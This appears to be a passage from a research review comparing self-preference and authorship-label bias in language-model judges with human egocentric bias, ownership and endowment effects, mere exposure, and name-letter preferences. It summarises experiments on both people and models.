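In the test most relevant to authorship, the prompt kept Gemma's earlier answer visible but credited it to another language model of similar size. Gemma changed the answer 33.2 per cent of the time, against 31.3 per cent when it was hidden, so the bias had disappeared. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model sticks to an answer only when the answer is its own. But the new prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which the original prompt had not done for Gemma's own answer. That may have led Gemma to give the answer less weight. Repeating the test with a stated accuracy equal to Gemma's own, about 75 per cent, would show whether it did.

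Choice-supportive bias also affects how models describe their options. In *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much more readily models credited good features to an option they had chosen than to one they had rejected. The difference was 0.32 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.12 for GPT-4o, and 0.07 or less for Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning on 2,500 examples, some of which evaluated the same feature once in a chosen option and once in a rejected one, cut GPT-4o's difference to 0.01. Because so little training nearly removed the bias in GPT-4o, it looks more like a learned habit of justifying choices than a fixed property of how models process their own text.

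These results may not carry over to longer work. Guey and Bougault found no sign that models resist valid corrections to their own drafts. Models may be more likely to keep a single-letter answer after "My answer is" than a draft with a visible fault.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models are more lenient towards an action when it appears in their own earlier turn of a conversation, but that merely telling a model it wrote the action has little effect. This seems to conflict with the label experiment on story constraints, where a bare statement of authorship moved scores by 0.43 points. Part of the difference is that Khullar and colleagues measured leniency against an ordinary prompt. Measured that way, the "own" label in the story experiment moved scores by only about 0.15 points.

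The rest of the difference probably comes from what the models were judging. Khullar and colleagues mostly asked whether code was correct or an action risky, and on those questions even a prompt crediting the work to another model changed little. Originality has no right answer to check against, so a label can probably sway those judgements more. The studies of unlabelled text also found more bias on subjective criteria. The results for research proposals fit this explanation only loosely, since the label raised novelty ratings but barely changed ratings of expected effectiveness. An experiment could show how much each factor matters by putting the same items in the model's own turn or the user's, under both labels, and asking about both originality and correctness.

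## How do people judge what is theirs, and why?

Psychologists have mostly studied how people judge their own work and belongings when they know these are theirs. Fewer studies have examined how people respond to something of their own when nobody has pointed out the connection, or when the researchers have hidden it. People often favour what is theirs in both situations, but probably for different reasons.

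### Credit for shared work

In the 1979 paper that introduced the term "egocentric bias", Ross and Sicoly asked 37 married couples how responsible each partner was for 20 household matters, such as making breakfast, shopping and making important decisions. The partners' claims added up to more than 100 per cent for 16 of the 20 matters, so at least some people overestimated their own share.

Ross and Sicoly thought that memory was an important cause. People are present for everything they do but miss much of what others do, so their own work comes to mind more easily when they estimate their share. Vanity is a more obvious explanation, since claiming a large share of the credit is flattering. Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006), in *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups*, accept that both play a part, but point out that vanity can't be the whole explanation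 because people also overestimate their share of the blame when a group does badly.

If memory affects how much credit people claim, changing what comes to mind should change the claim. Caruso and colleagues asked 101 people in a Harvard dining hall to think of a group project, then had half list three of their own contributions and half list ten. Those who listed three claimed a larger share of the project. In a group of four, they would claim 41 per cent on average and the others 34, when an even share is 25. Most people find it hard to think of ten contributions, and they tend to take the difficulty as a sign that they didn't do much. Both halves presumably wanted to look good, so vanity doesn't explain the difference.

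Caruso and colleagues also surveyed the authors of 145 journal articles, each with at least three authors, and 197 people replied. Some simply stated what percentage of the work they had done. The others first had to think about each co-author's contribution and then assign a percentage to everyone. These are the average shares that authors claimed for themselves:

| Position in the list of authors | Asked only about their own share | Asked to consider each co-author |
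|---|---|---|
| First | 59.7% | 56.1% |
| Second | 38.2% | 32.6% |
| Third | 30.0% | 25.3% |

Without counting any fourth or fifth author, the first column adds up to 128 per cent and the second to 114. These totals may exaggerate the bias, because fewer than half of the authors replied, and those who had done more of the work may have been more likely to reply. The difference between the columns is better evidence, because the researchers assigned articles to the two versions at random. Considering their co-authors lowered people's claims by about 4.6 percentage points, after adjusting for author position and the number of authors.

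Among authors who had considered their colleagues' contributions, those who claimed a larger share of the work tended to be less interested in working with the same people again (a correlation of −0.40). Among authors who had not, the two were almost unrelated. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people who really did more than their share notice this only when they look at what everyone else did.

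The memory explanation also predicts more overclaiming in larger groups, where there is more of other people's work to overlook. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that Schroeder, Caruso and Epley found this pattern. People should also claim too little of a task when they can think of few contributions of their own, even if the others did no more. *On the Genesis of Inflated (and Deflated) Judgments of Responsibility* (2006) traces both errors to people thinking mainly about their own part. Underclaiming is hard to explain by vanity because it doesn't flatter the person who does it.

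### Liking what one owns

People also overvalue things they did nothing to produce. In 1992, James Beggan asked people to rate several objects, supposedly for a survey of consumer preferences. Some participants had received one of the objects, a sleeve that keeps a drink can cold, as a gift. They rated it more favourably than people who did not own one. Beggan named this the mere ownership effect. It differs from overclaiming because the owners have no memories of working on the object to draw on.

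Beggan attributed the effect to self-enhancement, the wish to think well of oneself. In this account, people see what they own as part of themselves, so their good opinion of themselves extends to their belongings. In one experiment, people who had just failed at an unrelated task favoured their own object more, as if to make up for the failure.

Other researchers questioned what caused the effect and whether it was real. Watson and Winkelman (2005), in *'Perceived ownership' or cognitive dissonance?*, examined whether Beggan's participants were reducing cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and attitudes conflict. Someone who has spent time on a dull experiment for a trivial gift might decide that the gift is good, because that makes the time seem well spent. Barone, Shimp and Sprott failed to reproduce the effect in 1997. Their first study, with 149 participants,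 found practically no difference between owners and non-owners, and they suggested that the original result might have come from the experimenter's influence on the participants.

Białek, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Owning leads to valuing*, pooled 26 samples with 3,024 participants and found that owners rated an object 0.57 standard deviations higher than non-owners on average, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.46 to 0.69. At that size, a randomly chosen owner rates the object above a randomly chosen non-owner about 66 per cent of the time. The effect survived most of their corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. They still call the evidence suggestive, partly because many studies don't separate ownership from familiarity or from the experience of buying and selling.

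### The price of a mug

The best-known experiments on ownership are about trade. According to the Coase theorem in economics, when people can bargain at no cost, goods end up with those who value them most, whoever had them at the start. If an experimenter gives mugs to a random half of the people in a room, about half of the people who like mugs most will already have one. The rest of that group will want to buy one, so about half of the mugs should change hands.

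Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, tried this with 44 students at Cornell University. The researchers began with tokens that each student could redeem for a set sum, which varied by student. Students stated the prices at which they would buy or sell, and the researchers worked out the price at which supply met demand. The tokens traded almost exactly as theory predicts, with 33 sales in three rounds, so the students understood the rules and had no general reluctance to trade.

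Then the researchers gave 22 of the students a mug that cost $6 in the campus bookshop. Theory predicted 11 sales in each round, but over four rounds there were 4, 1, 2 and 2, so sales did not rise with practice. Pens sold better, at about 41 per cent of the predicted number. The median mug owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75. This gap between what owners demand and what others will pay is called the endowment effect.

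Either side could have caused the low number of sales, since owners might be reluctant to part with a mug or buyers reluctant to part with money. To find out which, Kahneman and colleagues added a group of "choosers", who had no mug and chose between receiving a mug and receiving various sums of cash. Choosers and sellers faced the same outcomes, because both went home with either a mug or the money. Only the sellers already thought of the mug as theirs. These were the median values:

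| Participants | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 students at Simon Fraser University | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| 117 students at the University of British Columbia | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

The choosers' values were much closer to the buyers' than to the sellers', so most of the gap between buyers and sellers comes from the sellers, who owned the mugs. Sellers being richer by one mug can't explain the gap, because the choosers were in the same financial position.

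An earlier experiment by Knetsch involved no money. Students who had received a mug could exchange it for a bar of Swiss chocolate, and 89 per cent kept the mug. In a second class, Knetsch gave out the chocolate instead, and 10 per cent exchanged it for a mug. When a third class chose between the two, 56 per cent took the mug.

Kahneman and colleagues explained the effect with loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Suppose a mug is worth $3 to someone who doesn't have one, and losses count double. Once that person owns the mug, giving it up feels like losing $6, so they won't sell for less. On this account, owners don't have to like the mug more than buyers do. Loss aversion doesn't apply to the tokens, which are only worth the money they bring in.

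### Ownership or fear of loss?

The mere ownership effect is another explanation, since owners may ask for more simply because they like the mug more. In the standard experiment, only the sellers own a mug, so the two explanations predict the same prices. *Bad riddance or good rubbish?* (Morewedge, Shu and colleagues, 2009) separated the two explanations by including buyers who already owned a mug.

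Lisa Shu describes an experiment in *Is the Endowment Effect Due to Loss Aversion or Mere Ownership?* in which ninety students saw the same kind of mug. Some said what they would pay for one, some were given one and said what they would sell it for, and some were given one and said what they would pay for a second. Owners buying a second mug aren't giving one up, so if loss aversion causes the endowment effect, they should offer no more than other buyers. If ownership causes it, their offers should be close to the sellers' prices.

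| Group | Average price for one mug |
|---|---|
| Buyers without a mug | $2.47 |
| Sellers | $4.26 |
| Owners buying a second mug | $4.52 |
| Buyers of two mugs together | $2.22 each |

The owners offered as much as the sellers demanded, and both groups rated the mug as more attractive, useful and stylish than the buyers did. The last group was included to test whether people will pay extra for a matching pair. They valued two mugs together at $4.44, slightly less than twice the price of one, so they would not pay extra.

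In another experiment by Morewedge and colleagues, which Big Think describes, participants acted as brokers who bought or sold a mug on someone else's behalf. The buyers' and sellers' brokers agreed on the price, and both traded at higher prices when they happened to own an identical mug. Brokers lose nothing when someone else's mug is traded, so Morewedge and colleagues concluded that ownership, rather than loss aversion, causes the endowment effect in the standard experiment.

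The evidence that ownership alone raises the price people put on something is stronger than the evidence that loss aversion adds nothing. Shu's experiment had only about 22 people in each group, and individual owners' prices varied widely, so it could easily have missed a one-dollar difference between owners' and sellers' prices. The owners were also pricing a second mug, so their liking must have spread to mugs of the same kind, beyond the one they already had.

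The feeling of ownership may matter more than legal ownership. Reb and Connolly (2007), in *Possession, feelings of ownership and the endowment effect*, varied whether people legally owned an object and whether they physically had it. Possession raised the price people put on the object, but legal ownership had no clear effect. Kahneman and colleagues had already noticed in informal trials that the endowment effect was more consistent when people held the object than when they only had a right to receive it later.

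Some economists dispute the endowment effect itself. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler reported in 2005 that the gap between buyers and sellers disappeared when participants had training, practice and anonymity. Another theory is that the gap arises because people dislike bad deals. Someone who values a mug at only $3, but knows it costs $6 in the shop, may refuse to sell it for $4 because that feels like being cheated, and refuse to buy it for $4 because it isn't worth that much to them. List's 2020 review, also called *Experimental tests of the endowment effect and the Coase theorem*, finds later evidence both for and against the conclusions of Kahneman and colleagues.

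Recent replications have had mixed results. *Impact of ownership on liking and value* (Ziano, Yao and colleagues, 2020) repeated two experiments in which people only imagined owning something, first with 311 Americans and then with 1,001. In one, participants imagined selling a case of good wine to a merchant or buying it from one, and sellers set higher prices in both samples, by 0.65 and 0.49 standard deviations. In the other, they imagined buying or selling a camera, and ownership made almost no difference. Sellers in the larger sample asked for $454 on average, while buyers offered $503.

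Ziano and colleagues considered several reasons for the difference but could not confirm any of them. One was that the wine's owner had supposedly kept it for ten years and might have grown attached to it. People who valued the wine highly were not especially likely to value the camera highly, which counts against the idea that some people generally overvalue whatever they own.

### Things people have made or chosen

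Making something gives people a further reason to value it. In *The IKEA Effect* (2012), Norton, Mochon and Ariely had some people assemble a plain IKEA storage box while others only inspected an assembled one. The builders bid $0.78 for their box and the others bid $0.48. In another experiment, people who folded paper cranes and frogs bid $0.23 for their own, almost as much as the $0.27 that other people bid for versions by experts. Other people bid only $0.05 for the amateur versions. The makers also expected others to agree with their valuations.

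Norton and colleagues proposed that effort creates the extra value, but only when it succeeds. When people failed to finish their box, or built something and then took it apart, the extra value largely disappeared. This suggests that people value the object partly as evidence of their own competence.

When people look back on a decision, they tend to credit good features to the option they chose and bad ones to the option they rejected. Henkel and Mather (2007), in *Memory Attributions for Choices*, found that people who misremembered their choice remembered the option they thought they had chosen more favourably than the one they had actually chosen. The bias therefore can't come from the chosen option having suited them better from the start. People seem to reconstruct the details of a decision from their belief about which option they chose, and they assume they had good reasons for choosing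 it.

People can greatly overestimate their own work when they have a lot at stake. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues asked researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, to estimate each paper's chance of acceptance before the decisions came out. The median estimate was 70 per cent, but the conference accepted about 25 per cent of submissions.

Authors may be too optimistic because they overrate their own work, or because they think the conference is more generous than it is, in which case they would be too hopeful about a stranger's paper as well. The survey can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't ask authors about other people's papers. It did ask authors with several papers to rank them by scientific contribution. Although authors were far too optimistic about their papers overall, their rankings disagreed with the conference's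 decisions about a third of the time, which is about as often as co-authors disagreed with one another.

At least 30 per cent of respondents, including authors of rejected papers, said that the reviews had improved their opinion of their own paper. Reviews can presumably show authors strengths they had overlooked, but authors may also become surer of their work after dismissing criticism they find weak.

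### Liking what is familiar

All these effects depend on people knowing, or believing, that something is theirs. But people may also like their own things because they have seen them so often. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Robert Zajonc (1968) presented people with invented words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of faces, some of them up to 25 times. They gave more favourable ratings to the ones they had seen more often, although they knew nothing else about them.

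People can come to prefer something they have seen before even when they don't recognise it. In 1980, Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc flashed irregular eight-sided shapes on a screen for a thousandth of a second each. They then paired each old shape with a new one and asked people which they liked better and which they had seen before. People identified the old shape 48 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, but preferred it 60 per cent of the time. Robert Bornstein's 1989 review of more than 200 experiments confirmed that exposure generally increases liking. The effect was stronger when people had seen the material only briefly, and liking could fall again after many repetitions.

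Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004), in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, explained this effect as one case of a broader rule. They proposed that processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes something in, feels mildly pleasant, and that people mistake this pleasure for a response to the object. Repetition, symmetry, strong contrast and being a typical example of its kind all make an object easier to take in, and people tend to like all of these. In one of their earlier experiments, people liked a drawing more when a faint outline of it had appeared just before than when the outline of a different drawing had.

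The fluency effect tends to weaken when people can see where the ease comes from. Someone who knows that a picture feels familiar because they saw it a minute ago can discount the feeling. Mere ownership is different, because people know why the object is special to them and like it anyway. Equal familiarity doesn't remove the ownership effect either. In Shu's experiment, owners valued the mug more even though everyone looked at it for the same length of time.

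### The letters of one's own name

The Belgian psychologist Jozef Nuttin reported in 1985 that people like the letters in their own names more than other letters. In a larger study, *Affective consequences of mere ownership* (1987), 2,047 people who spoke 12 different languages picked the six letters they found most attractive. The probability of picking a given letter was 0.30 if it was in their name, 0.33 if it was in their first name, and 0.20 if it was not in their name. Because a person's name is both familiar and their own, it is hard to tell which of these makes them like its letters.

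Ziano and colleagues repeated this with 311 Americans and found a larger difference, 0.40 against 0.20. They compared how often people chose each letter when it was in their first name and when it was not, so that a letter everybody likes could not create the effect. They asked for participants' names only at the end, but the consent form had said they would ask, so some people may have had their name in mind while choosing.

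The effect size that Ziano and colleagues report, 1.08 standard deviations, looks much larger than the ones for wine and mugs, but the figures aren't comparable. Theirs was calculated across the 26 letters of the alphabet, and the others across people. Average scores for letters vary less than individual people's scores, because averaging over hundreds of participants smooths out individual tastes.

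Nuttin took the preference as a sign that people find things more attractive simply because they belong to them, even if they aren't thinking about the connection. Many psychologists have since used the preference to measure implicit self-esteem, the good feelings about oneself that a person may not report. Familiarity could also contribute, since somebody called Zoe sees and writes the letter Z much more often than most people do. Ziano and colleagues doubt that people think of their letters as property. They also found no link between how much people favoured their own letters and how much they overpriced the wine or the camera, which suggests that the two effects have different causes.

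Pelham, Mirenberg and Jones (2002) made the stronger claim that the preference affects major life decisions. They counted 482 dentists in the United States called Dennis, but only 257 called Walter and 270 called Jerry, although the three names were about equally common in the population. They called this "implicit egotism" and found similar patterns in where people lived.

Uri Simonsohn (2011), in *Spurious?*, reproduced these patterns but offered more ordinary explanations. Names go in and out of fashion, so Walters were on average much older than Dennises, and fewer of them were still working in any job, including dentistry. Names also vary by region and ethnic group, which can bring people with similar names together even if they aren't drawn to their own letters. Pelham and Carvallo defended the original claim in a reply. It is well established that people like their own letters, but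 not that this liking influences their careers, marriages or where they live.

### One's own work in disguise

Very few experiments have had people judge something they produced without telling them it was theirs. In *I Like My Voice Better* (2013), Hughes and Harrison had 80 people rate the attractiveness of recorded voices, without mentioning that each person's own voice was among them. People rated their own voice higher than they rated other voices, and higher than other people rated it. They may have recognised their voice, and they were certainly used to hearing it, though a person's voice sounds different to them when they speak than in a recording. The study can't show whether recognition, familiarity or a good opinion of oneself raised the ratings.

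People can recognise some of their own work. In *Perceiving Action Identity*, Repp and Knoblich (2004) recorded 12 pianists playing mostly unfamiliar excerpts. Several months later, each pianist listened to all the recordings and rated how likely it was that they were the player. The pianists rated their own performances higher than anyone else's, and editing out differences in tempo and loudness had little effect. Repp and Knoblich suggest that listeners imagine how they would play the piece and notice how well the recording matches. They measured only recognition, so the study doesn't show whether the pianists preferred their own playing.

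In the most informative experiment, from *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues had people solve short logic problems and give a reason for each answer. The participants then saw another person's answer and reason for each problem and could change their minds. For one problem, the researchers switched the two, presenting the participant's own answer and reason as the other person's, and a different answer as the participant's.

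Some participants noticed that an argument presented as someone else's was their own. Among those who did not, 56 per cent in one experiment and 58 per cent in another rejected the argument, which they had written a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it when it was wrong than when it was right, so they were not just dismissing whatever they thought came from someone else. Trouche and colleagues conclude that people examine other people's reasons more carefully than their own.

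Besides carelessness about their own reasons, commitment may explain why people rejected their own arguments. The switch also made them believe they had given a different answer, so they may have been defending that answer, as Henkel and Mather's participants favoured the option they thought they had chosen. An experiment that attributed the argument to someone else without changing the answer participants thought they had given would separate the two explanations. Under either one, a strong liking for one's own words seems unlikely. The arguments were in the participants' own wording and reflected how they had been thinking, which should have made them easy to follow, yet most people rejected them.

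Studies in which people know something is theirs correspond to experiments in which a model is told or shown who wrote a text, and studies in which people do not know this correspond to experiments with unlabelled text.

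## Does the models' bias have a human counterpart?

Comparing self-preference in models with egocentric bias in people requires tests in which a change would affect the behaviour if it had one cause but not if it had another. For example, two people may avoid a restaurant, one because it is expensive and the other because the food once made them ill. Their behaviour looks the same until the restaurant halves its prices and only the first person comes back.

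The table lists seven such tests. "Not tested" means none of the studies described so far ran the test, though others may have.

| Test | Possible cause | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring one's own work when it is unlabelled | Recognition, or judging by the taste that produced it | Yes for recorded voices (Hughes and Harrison); not tested for writing | Mixed: after controls for quality, some judges favour their own text and others mark it down |
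| Favouring another's work labelled as one's own | A belief about ownership | Not tested for work; people like a gift more once they own it (Beggan) | Yes: 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the label "another language model" |
| Devaluing one's own work labelled as another's | A belief about ownership | Yes: over half of those who didn't notice the switch rejected their own argument (Trouche and colleagues) | Yes: the judge's own selections lost as much as other models' did |
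| Favouring familiar things by anyone | Ease of processing | Yes (Zajonc) | Probably, but nobody has varied predictability alone for an LLM judge |
| Spread to associated people and firms | An identity that extends to its surroundings | Yes for the letters of one's name; disputed for careers | Yes for firms, more weakly for chief executives (Lehr and colleagues) |
| Dependence on effort | Pride in one's own competence | Yes: people bid $0.78 for a box they had built and $0.48 for one they had not (Norton and colleagues) | Not tested |
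| Sticking to earlier choices | Commitment | Yes: people think better of the option they believe they chose (Henkel and Mather) | Yes: Gemma changed 13.1 per cent of its answers when it could see them and 32.5 per cent when it could not |

Few rows compare people and models under the same conditions. The human results come mostly from people who knew that the item was their own, while most research on LLM judges uses unlabelled text.

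### The case for a counterpart

The closest match is between authorship labels and mere ownership, people's tendency to like things more because they own them. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found that scores depended on who the prompt said had made a selection, not on who had actually made it. Similarly, Beggan's participants liked a drink sleeve more once it was theirs, although they hadn't made it. The effects are also fairly close in size. The label had its largest effect on dimensionality, where it moved scores by about a third of a standard deviation, while Białek and colleagues found an ownership effect of 0.57 standard deviations in people. The comparison is rough because the first figure reflects the spread across ten judges and their selections, and the second reflects the spread across people.

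Commitment to an earlier choice works similarly in models and people. Gemma stopped sticking to its visible answer when the prompt credited that answer to another model. Like the preferences of Henkel and Mather's participants, its preference depended on which choice it treated as its own rather than which it had actually made.

Familiarity also has a plausible human counterpart in processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information. Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc's participants preferred shapes they had seen before, even though they could only guess which ones those were. Some model judges similarly prefer their own answers without recognising them. In Mahbub and Feng's test, Mistral Small hardly ever identified its own answers, yet it still chose them in most of the cases when those answers were wrong. Ease of processing alone can account for both results, without any sense of self.

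Self-preference in models can spread to things associated with the model, as it does in people. Lehr and colleagues repeated their word-pairing task with the names of companies. When the prompt identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, the model favoured OpenAI over Google in 97.9 per cent of pairings. When the prompt identified it as Gemini, the figure fell to 10 per cent. Models identified as Kingo, an invented name, favoured Ramp AI, the fictitious company that had supposedly trained them.

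Lehr and colleagues point out that people's loyalty to their own group also gives way to status. Old people show a weaker automatic preference for their own age group than young people do for theirs. Similarly, GPT-4o favoured Google's chief executive even when told that it was ChatGPT.

### Labels that sway both people and models

These parallels come from separate studies that used different materials for people and for models. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same task. They took 150 health questions with answers by human professionals and had GPT-4o write a second answer to each. Each answer appeared under the label "Human Authored" or "AI-Generated", regardless of who had written it. Forty people without medical training each rated their trust in 12 answers on a five-point scale, and eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, rated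 the answers on the same scale.

These are the people's average ratings:

| Answer really by | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

People rated answers about 0.13 points higher when they were labelled human. All eight models also rated answers labelled human higher, and the difference was statistically significant for most of them. Both people and models rated GPT-4o's answers as more trustworthy than the professionals', whatever the label.

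Sun and colleagues then compared how people and models processed the labels. Eye-tracking showed that people looked more at a "human" label than at an "AI" label, and that they read the answer more closely when it was labelled AI. For six open models, the researchers measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the model's next step. The models gave more attention per token to the label than to the answer, and more to a "human" label than to an "AI" label. Their ratings were also less certain when the label said AI.

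The parallel between human gaze and model attention is weak evidence of a shared process, and Sun and colleagues claim only that the two are functionally alike. A meaningless placeholder label, "[TAG]", received the most attention, so attention to a label does not measure trust in it.

A bigger problem for the case for a counterpart is that the models favoured the label "human", which describes a person's own kind but not a model's. If models favoured whatever is like themselves, they should have trusted the answers labelled AI. Two further studies also found that models favoured text credited to people. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and 13 models chose between literary passages, some with true labels and some with AI text labelled as human. The labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points towards text labelled as human, and the models' choices by 34.3. In *Source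 framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models agreed slightly less with statements credited to a language model than with the same statements credited to a person, though the shifts were below one per cent.

The results fit together if models associate each kind of author with a reputation. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* cites a 2025 paper by Marioriyad and colleagues, *The Silent Judge*, which found that judges rank expert sources highest, followed by human, language model and unknown sources. Language models are near the bottom, which may be why the label "another language model" hurt a selection more than "your own" helped it.

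People and models don't always respond to labels in the same way. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) showed comments containing logical fallacies to 505 people. The comments were labelled as written by a person, an AI or both, or had no label. People were more likely to fall for the fallacies when the label named a human as the main author. The label made much less difference to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Labels on health answers had swayed GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the effect of labels on models seems to depend on the task. A model can check for a fallacy from the text alone, whereas trust in medical advice depends partly on who gives it.

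### The case against a counterpart

People who overrate a mug because they own it did not design it, and it need not suit their taste any better than another mug. But a model judges its text with the same weights that produced it, so one learned taste could guide both the writing and the judgement, even if the model has no concept of the text being its own. Lehr and colleagues themselves raise this possibility, comparing such a model to a writer who imitates an admired author and then rates their own prose highly because they like the style. The human counterpart of a model's preference for its own unlabelled text may then be just consistent taste, which psychologists would not call egocentric.

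People also write to their own taste, which could lead them to favour their own work as models do, but nobody has shown this. Repp and Knoblich tested whether pianists recognised their own playing, not whether they preferred it.

Models also differ from people in what "self" refers to. A popular model takes part in many conversations at once, and researchers count the output of every copy as its own. Ross and Sicoly used memory to explain overclaiming, but memory can't explain the behaviour of a model judging in a fresh prompt. Gemma shows something like commitment, but only when its earlier answer is in the conversation, where it can work as a record. People can count a family or a team as part of themselves, though, so a self with many members isn't wholly foreign to them.

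A model's "self" is also easier to change than a person's. One line of prompt transferred GPT-4o's preference to a rival and then to a model that does not exist. Lehr and colleagues note that the same experiment on people would be unethical and impractical. An experimenter can quickly make someone the owner of a mug, but can't give them a different identity. The best reply to this objection is that the prompt quickly supplies what a person acquires over a childhood. How fast an identity can change is weak evidence about its effects once it is in place, and the preference for "me" looked much the same under every name.

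Effort and loss are harder to find in a model. A model that writes a story does not get tired or give up an evening. Researchers could still test for an effect of effort by having a model work on a proposal over many turns. In Norton and colleagues' experiments, effort added value mainly when it succeeded, so the model would finish the proposal in some runs and abandon it in others. Researchers would then compare its rating of that proposal with its rating of an equally good one that it received complete. They have already looked for signs of loss by asking models to buy and sell.

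### Buying and selling

The endowment effect extends beyond students trading mugs. *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) replicated it for lotteries in four surveys of 4,000 American adults, who had real money at stake.

The first tests on models seemed to find the same thing. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to take the perspective of a coin collector who had found a rare coin two years earlier and an identical one that day. The local museum wanted one of them. GPT-3.5 kept the older coin in 37 of 40 trials, and so did 34 of 40 people. The reason GPT-3.5 gave most often was the coin's sentimental value, and 22 of the people gave similar reasons, such as attachment or nostalgia.

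The prompt asked GPT-3.5 to imagine what a collector would do. The model had not itself owned the coin for two years, and a novelist who has never collected anything could give the same answer. The collector also owned both coins when choosing, so the test measures attachment to an old possession, not the difference between owning a coin and not owning it.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases in management decisions. On average the endowment effect ranked 27th. Status-quo bias, people's tendency to leave things as they are, was reversed, so the models preferred change. Yet loss aversion ranked seventh, with an average score of 0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1. If loss aversion causes the endowment effect, as Kahneman and colleagues argued, models that show loss aversion should also show the endowment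 effect. Either the two biases are connected differently in these models than in people, or the tests did not measure them as the human experiments do.

The newest result, however, is the opposite of the human pattern. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked open models to price small items such as a mug, a notebook and an umbrella, and all the models they tested priced the items lower as sellers than as buyers. As sellers, the models had just received the item and named the lowest price they would accept. As buyers, they did not own it and named the highest price they would pay. Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons before answering, would sell for $5.17 on average and buy for $7.89.

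Tak and colleagues first suspected that the model read "selling" as getting rid of something unwanted. The selling price was $3.84 in a version where the owner did want to be rid of the item, and $4.13 in one where the item was an unexpected gift that somebody else wanted to buy. Both prices were far below $7.89. The researchers suggest that post-training makes models so considerate that they ask a fair price instead of holding out for more.

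Loss aversion can't explain the result. In a separate test with coin-toss gambles, Qwen3 weighted gains and losses of the same size roughly equally. By Kahneman and colleagues' explanation, an owner who does this should buy and sell at the same price, but the model's buying price was higher than its selling price, the reverse of the usual gap.

The wording of the questions may have created the gap. Suppose the model estimates that the items cost about $6.50 in a shop. If it treats "the minimum you would accept" as an instruction to go somewhat lower and "the maximum you would pay" as an instruction to go somewhat higher, it will answer much as Qwen3-4B did. Qwen3-4B's two prices average $6.53. Ownership would then play no part in the gap. Kahneman and colleagues asked their "choosers" to choose between the item and a sum of money. Asking the model to do the same would test whether its price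 depends on already having the item.

Stated prices may be an unreliable measure of how models value things. The LessWrong post *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes an experiment with four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and 28 pairs of gambles. When asked which of two sales leads to call first, the models recommended the one with the better chance of a small job, but they put a higher price on the one with a smaller chance of a bigger job. If a model's valuation depends on how the question is asked, the model may not have a single valuation for ownership to change.

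The human comparison is also less clear-cut than the mug experiments suggest. Tak and colleagues' models only imagined owning things, so the fairest comparison is with people who did the same. In Ziano and colleagues' larger sample, such sellers asked more than buyers offered for wine but slightly less for a camera. The models' reversed gap looks closer to the camera result than to the mug results.

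### Talk learned from people

A third possibility is that models repeat how people talk, without having a human-like bias or a distinct one of their own. People write warmly about their own children, home towns and ideas, and a model learns to continue such writing. It might then call "your own selection" original because people usually write that way about things that are theirs.

Several results fit the idea that models learn their bias from people. GPT-4o paired "me" with pleasant words almost every time, even when its prompt gave it no identity. The preference for human authors is also easier to explain as learned from people than as self-favouritism, since it works against the model. Sun and colleagues cautiously suggest that post-training on human preferences may pass on people's habit of trusting a label. In that case, a model could have a human bias without the motives that people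 have for it.

A model that learns a bias by imitating people need not show it to the same degree. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer a passage labelled human, and a model learns that proportion. If it then always gives its most probable answer, it will choose the passage labelled human every time. This may partly explain why the labels in *The human-authorship halo* shifted models' judgments two and a half times as much as people's.

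People's descriptions of their experiences can also differ from the experiences themselves. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), which asked ten models how they would feel about winning and losing money, points out that human language leans towards the positive while experience leans towards the negative. A model that learned from what people write could pick up the positive lean without the negative one. This would explain why a model might praise what is "mine" yet show no reluctance to give it up.

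Suri and colleagues describe three ways language could connect the two kinds of bias. First, patterns in language might drive the effect in both people and models. Second, language might drive the effect in models but only trigger other processes in people, such as saving effort. Third, models might have learned from language the same concepts that produce the effect in people. Only the second makes the resemblance superficial. The third is hard to tell apart from a shared bias, because a concept of ownership that guides judgement has the same effect wherever it came from.

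To test whether the judge is imitating people's bias, a prompt could say that a reviewer is scoring her own selection and ask what score she will give. If the judge predicts that she will add 0.4 points, and itself adds about 0.4 points when the selection is labelled "your own", it may be imitating what authors do. A stronger test would use settings where authors usually belittle their work, such as a modest preface, because the imitation hypothesis predicts that the judge will then give lower scores to work labelled as its own.

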